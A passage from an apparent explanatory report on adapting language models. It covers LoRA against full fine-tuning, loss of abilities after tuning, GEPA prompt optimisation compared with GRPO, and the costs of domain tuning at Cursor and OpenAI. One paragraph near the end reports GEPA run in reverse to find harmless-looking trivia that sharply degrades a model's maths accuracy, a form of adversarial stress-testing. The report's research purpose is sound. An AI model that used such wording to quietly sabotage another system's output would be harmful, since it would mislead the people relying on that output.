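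Code and mathematics are harder for LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites earlier work on Llama-2-7B where LoRA ranks of 16 and 64 performed worse than full tuning in these domains. A rank of 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining, which uses far more data. LoRA therefore suits a developer with thousands of examples better than one with billions of tokens of code.

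LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a model in different ways even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different internal structures. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, which could help preserve the model's other abilities.

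### What tuning can damage

Training on one kind of data changes weights that other abilities depend on, so the model may lose some of its earlier knowledge. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Llama-13B fell from 42.5 to 30.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across subjects, after tuning on one set of machine-written instructions. After tuning on another set, it fell from 36.9 to 2.8 on BBH. Part of the BBH drop may be due to format, as it was for the Baidu model with the missing end token.

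Lin and colleagues also found an example of a single fact lost after tuning. When asked whether Facebook, the company, had changed its name, the base Mistral-7B with the URIAL prompt correctly gave the new name, Meta, while the tuned version answered that the name had not changed.

Tuning can still make newer models lose abilities, even in the domain it targets. In the 2026 tests by Chang and colleagues, instruction tuning lowered DeepSeek-Coder-33B's score at filling in missing code by more than 50 points, and tuning on a large public dataset lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on BigCodeBench by almost 12 points. The training data didn't cover those uses well.

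Tuning can also make the next round of tuning harder. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B models with reinforcement learning on one task and then on HoVer-hard, which asks whether several documents together support a claim. The model trained first on physics reached 19.9% on HoVer-hard. When the first task was mathematics, accuracy on HoVer-hard fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run, although a model without the earlier training learned the task normally. Such an abrupt collapse may involve the form of the answers as well as the reasoning, but in either case the earlier training made the model a bad starting point for the new task.

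Developers can limit such damage by mixing in data from earlier training and changing the weights more slowly. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, NVIDIA took 20% of its mid-training data from the original pretraining data. It also used a learning rate five times lower for its larger model to protect general abilities.

Tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In Yang's experiment with a small mathematics model, supervised tuning roughly halved the number of different answers per problem, and reinforcement learning cut it by more than three-quarters. This is a drawback for someone who samples many attempts and picks the best.

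Tuning doesn't always cause this loss. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent whose average score and best score over several attempts both kept rising during reinforcement learning. It may have helped that Cursor never trained on the same task twice and that coding tasks usually allow more than one good solution. However, these scores measure only success, and a model can solve more tasks while its solutions become more alike.

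### Improving the prompt of a tuned model

Most developers don't start from a base model. They have an assistant that already follows instructions and want it to do one job better, either by training its weights further or by improving its prompt. Programs can now write the prompt. GEPA, one of the best known, works like this:

1. It runs the current prompt on a few training tasks and records the model's output, the score and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
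2. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. The program tries the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score improves, it tests the prompt on a larger validation set.
4. It chooses the next prompt to rewrite from those that hold the best score on at least one validation task, so a prompt with an unusual strength isn't thrown away.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average score.

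One of the test systems answers questions that need two searches. Its original prompt only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first result. GEPA's version explained that the second search should look for what the first one missed. For example, if the summary covers the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

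*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on Qwen3-8B, with 24,000 GRPO attempts per task. The scores are percentages.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
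| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA outscored GRPO on five of the six tasks with far fewer attempts. Its big gains came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where a written rule can specify what to search for next. GRPO did better on AIME, perhaps because it is harder to write a rule that improves a model's competition mathematics. AIME has only 30 problems, so the six-point difference is about two problems. The main experiment used LoRA for GRPO, and full tuning gave a similar result.

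With longer training, prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from training the weights, according to Tiwari and colleagues, who include GEPA's lead author. They alternated between improving a set of prompts with GEPA and training the model while it used them. They fitted a curve to each training run to estimate where accuracy would level off. That estimate was higher for the combined method than for reinforcement learning alone in all three tests: 47.4% against 43.0% at predicting the output of code, 49.2% against 46.4% in mathematics, and 25.0% against 17.3% on HoVer-hard.

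The combination also did less damage to the model. At equal accuracy, the model's token probabilities had moved up to 70% less from where they started, as measured by KL divergence. When one model was trained on three tasks in turn, reinforcement learning alone raised the score on the second task, code prediction, only from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the combined method reached 39.8%. This is probably because the prompt can hold task-specific instructions that the weights would otherwise have to store.

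Supervised tuning has had fewer direct tests against prompt optimisation. Databricks compared the two by using GPT-4.1 to extract structured records from business documents. Tuning added 1.9 points, prompt optimisation with GEPA added 2.1, and using both added 4.8. The 0.2-point difference is too small to show which method is better, and Databricks has an interest in the result because it helped develop GEPA and sells it as part of a product. The larger gain from using both suggests that the two methods fixed different errors.

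The prompt optimizer GEPA needs a reasonable budget of calls. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), it returned its original five-word prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs when limited to 250 calls. With 1,000 calls, this happened in only 5% of runs, and the average score rose by 4.8 points.

Unlike tuned weights, an optimised prompt can be reused on a different model. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini prompts that had been optimised with GEPA on Qwen3-8B, its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

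But a careless prompt can do as much harm as careless tuning. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to find wording that lowers scores without contradicting the task. A few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its response by copying the answer placeholder instead of filling it in. Deleting the trivia repairs the damage at once, which is an advantage over retraining.

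None of these experiments uses a prompt in place of a base model's first tuning. Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's success partly to recent models being better at following instructions, so a base model might gain much less from a long, detailed prompt.

### Who still tunes for a domain?

Makers of coding agents still tune their models. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor first continued pretraining on a lot of code, then did a short stage of supervised tuning, and finally used reinforcement learning in the same scaffold its customers use. In a smaller experiment with a Qwen coding model, Cursor varied the amount of continued pretraining and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards. According to *Cursor Fits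 Its Model to Its Agent* (2026), the company followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5.

The main benefit is price. Cursor tests models on tasks from its own engineers' sessions, and these were some of its results in July 2026:

| Model | Score, % | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 Max | 72.9 | $18.02 |
| GPT-5.5 Extra High | 64.3 | $4.37 |
| Opus 4.8 Max | 63.8 | $7.59 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | $0.55 |

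Composer 2.5 came within about a point of GPT-5.5 for an eighth of the price, but it was almost ten points behind the best general model. The comparison favours Composer because Cursor wrote the tasks, trained the model in its own scaffold and sets its price. Still, replacing GPT-5.5 with Composer saves $3.82 per task, while dropping the short URIAL prompt saves a hundredth of a cent per call. If such a tuning project cost $10 million, it would break even after about 2.6 million tasks. A popular product could plausibly reach that volume, but most companies could not.

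Smaller developers can rent the equipment. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Tinker had opened to all customers and could tune Kimi K2, another model with a trillion parameters. Cursor also trained through an outside platform, hosted by Fireworks AI, according to a statement from Kimi's developers that Willison (2026) reproduces.

OpenAI, by contrast, is phasing out its self-service tuning. Its 2025 report for businesses, quoted by the software company Tessl, compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a tuned one to a tailored suit. In May 2026 it closed the service to new customers, and in July to those who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, but their existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. Customers who relied on the service will then have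 to improve their prompts or tune a model from elsewhere.
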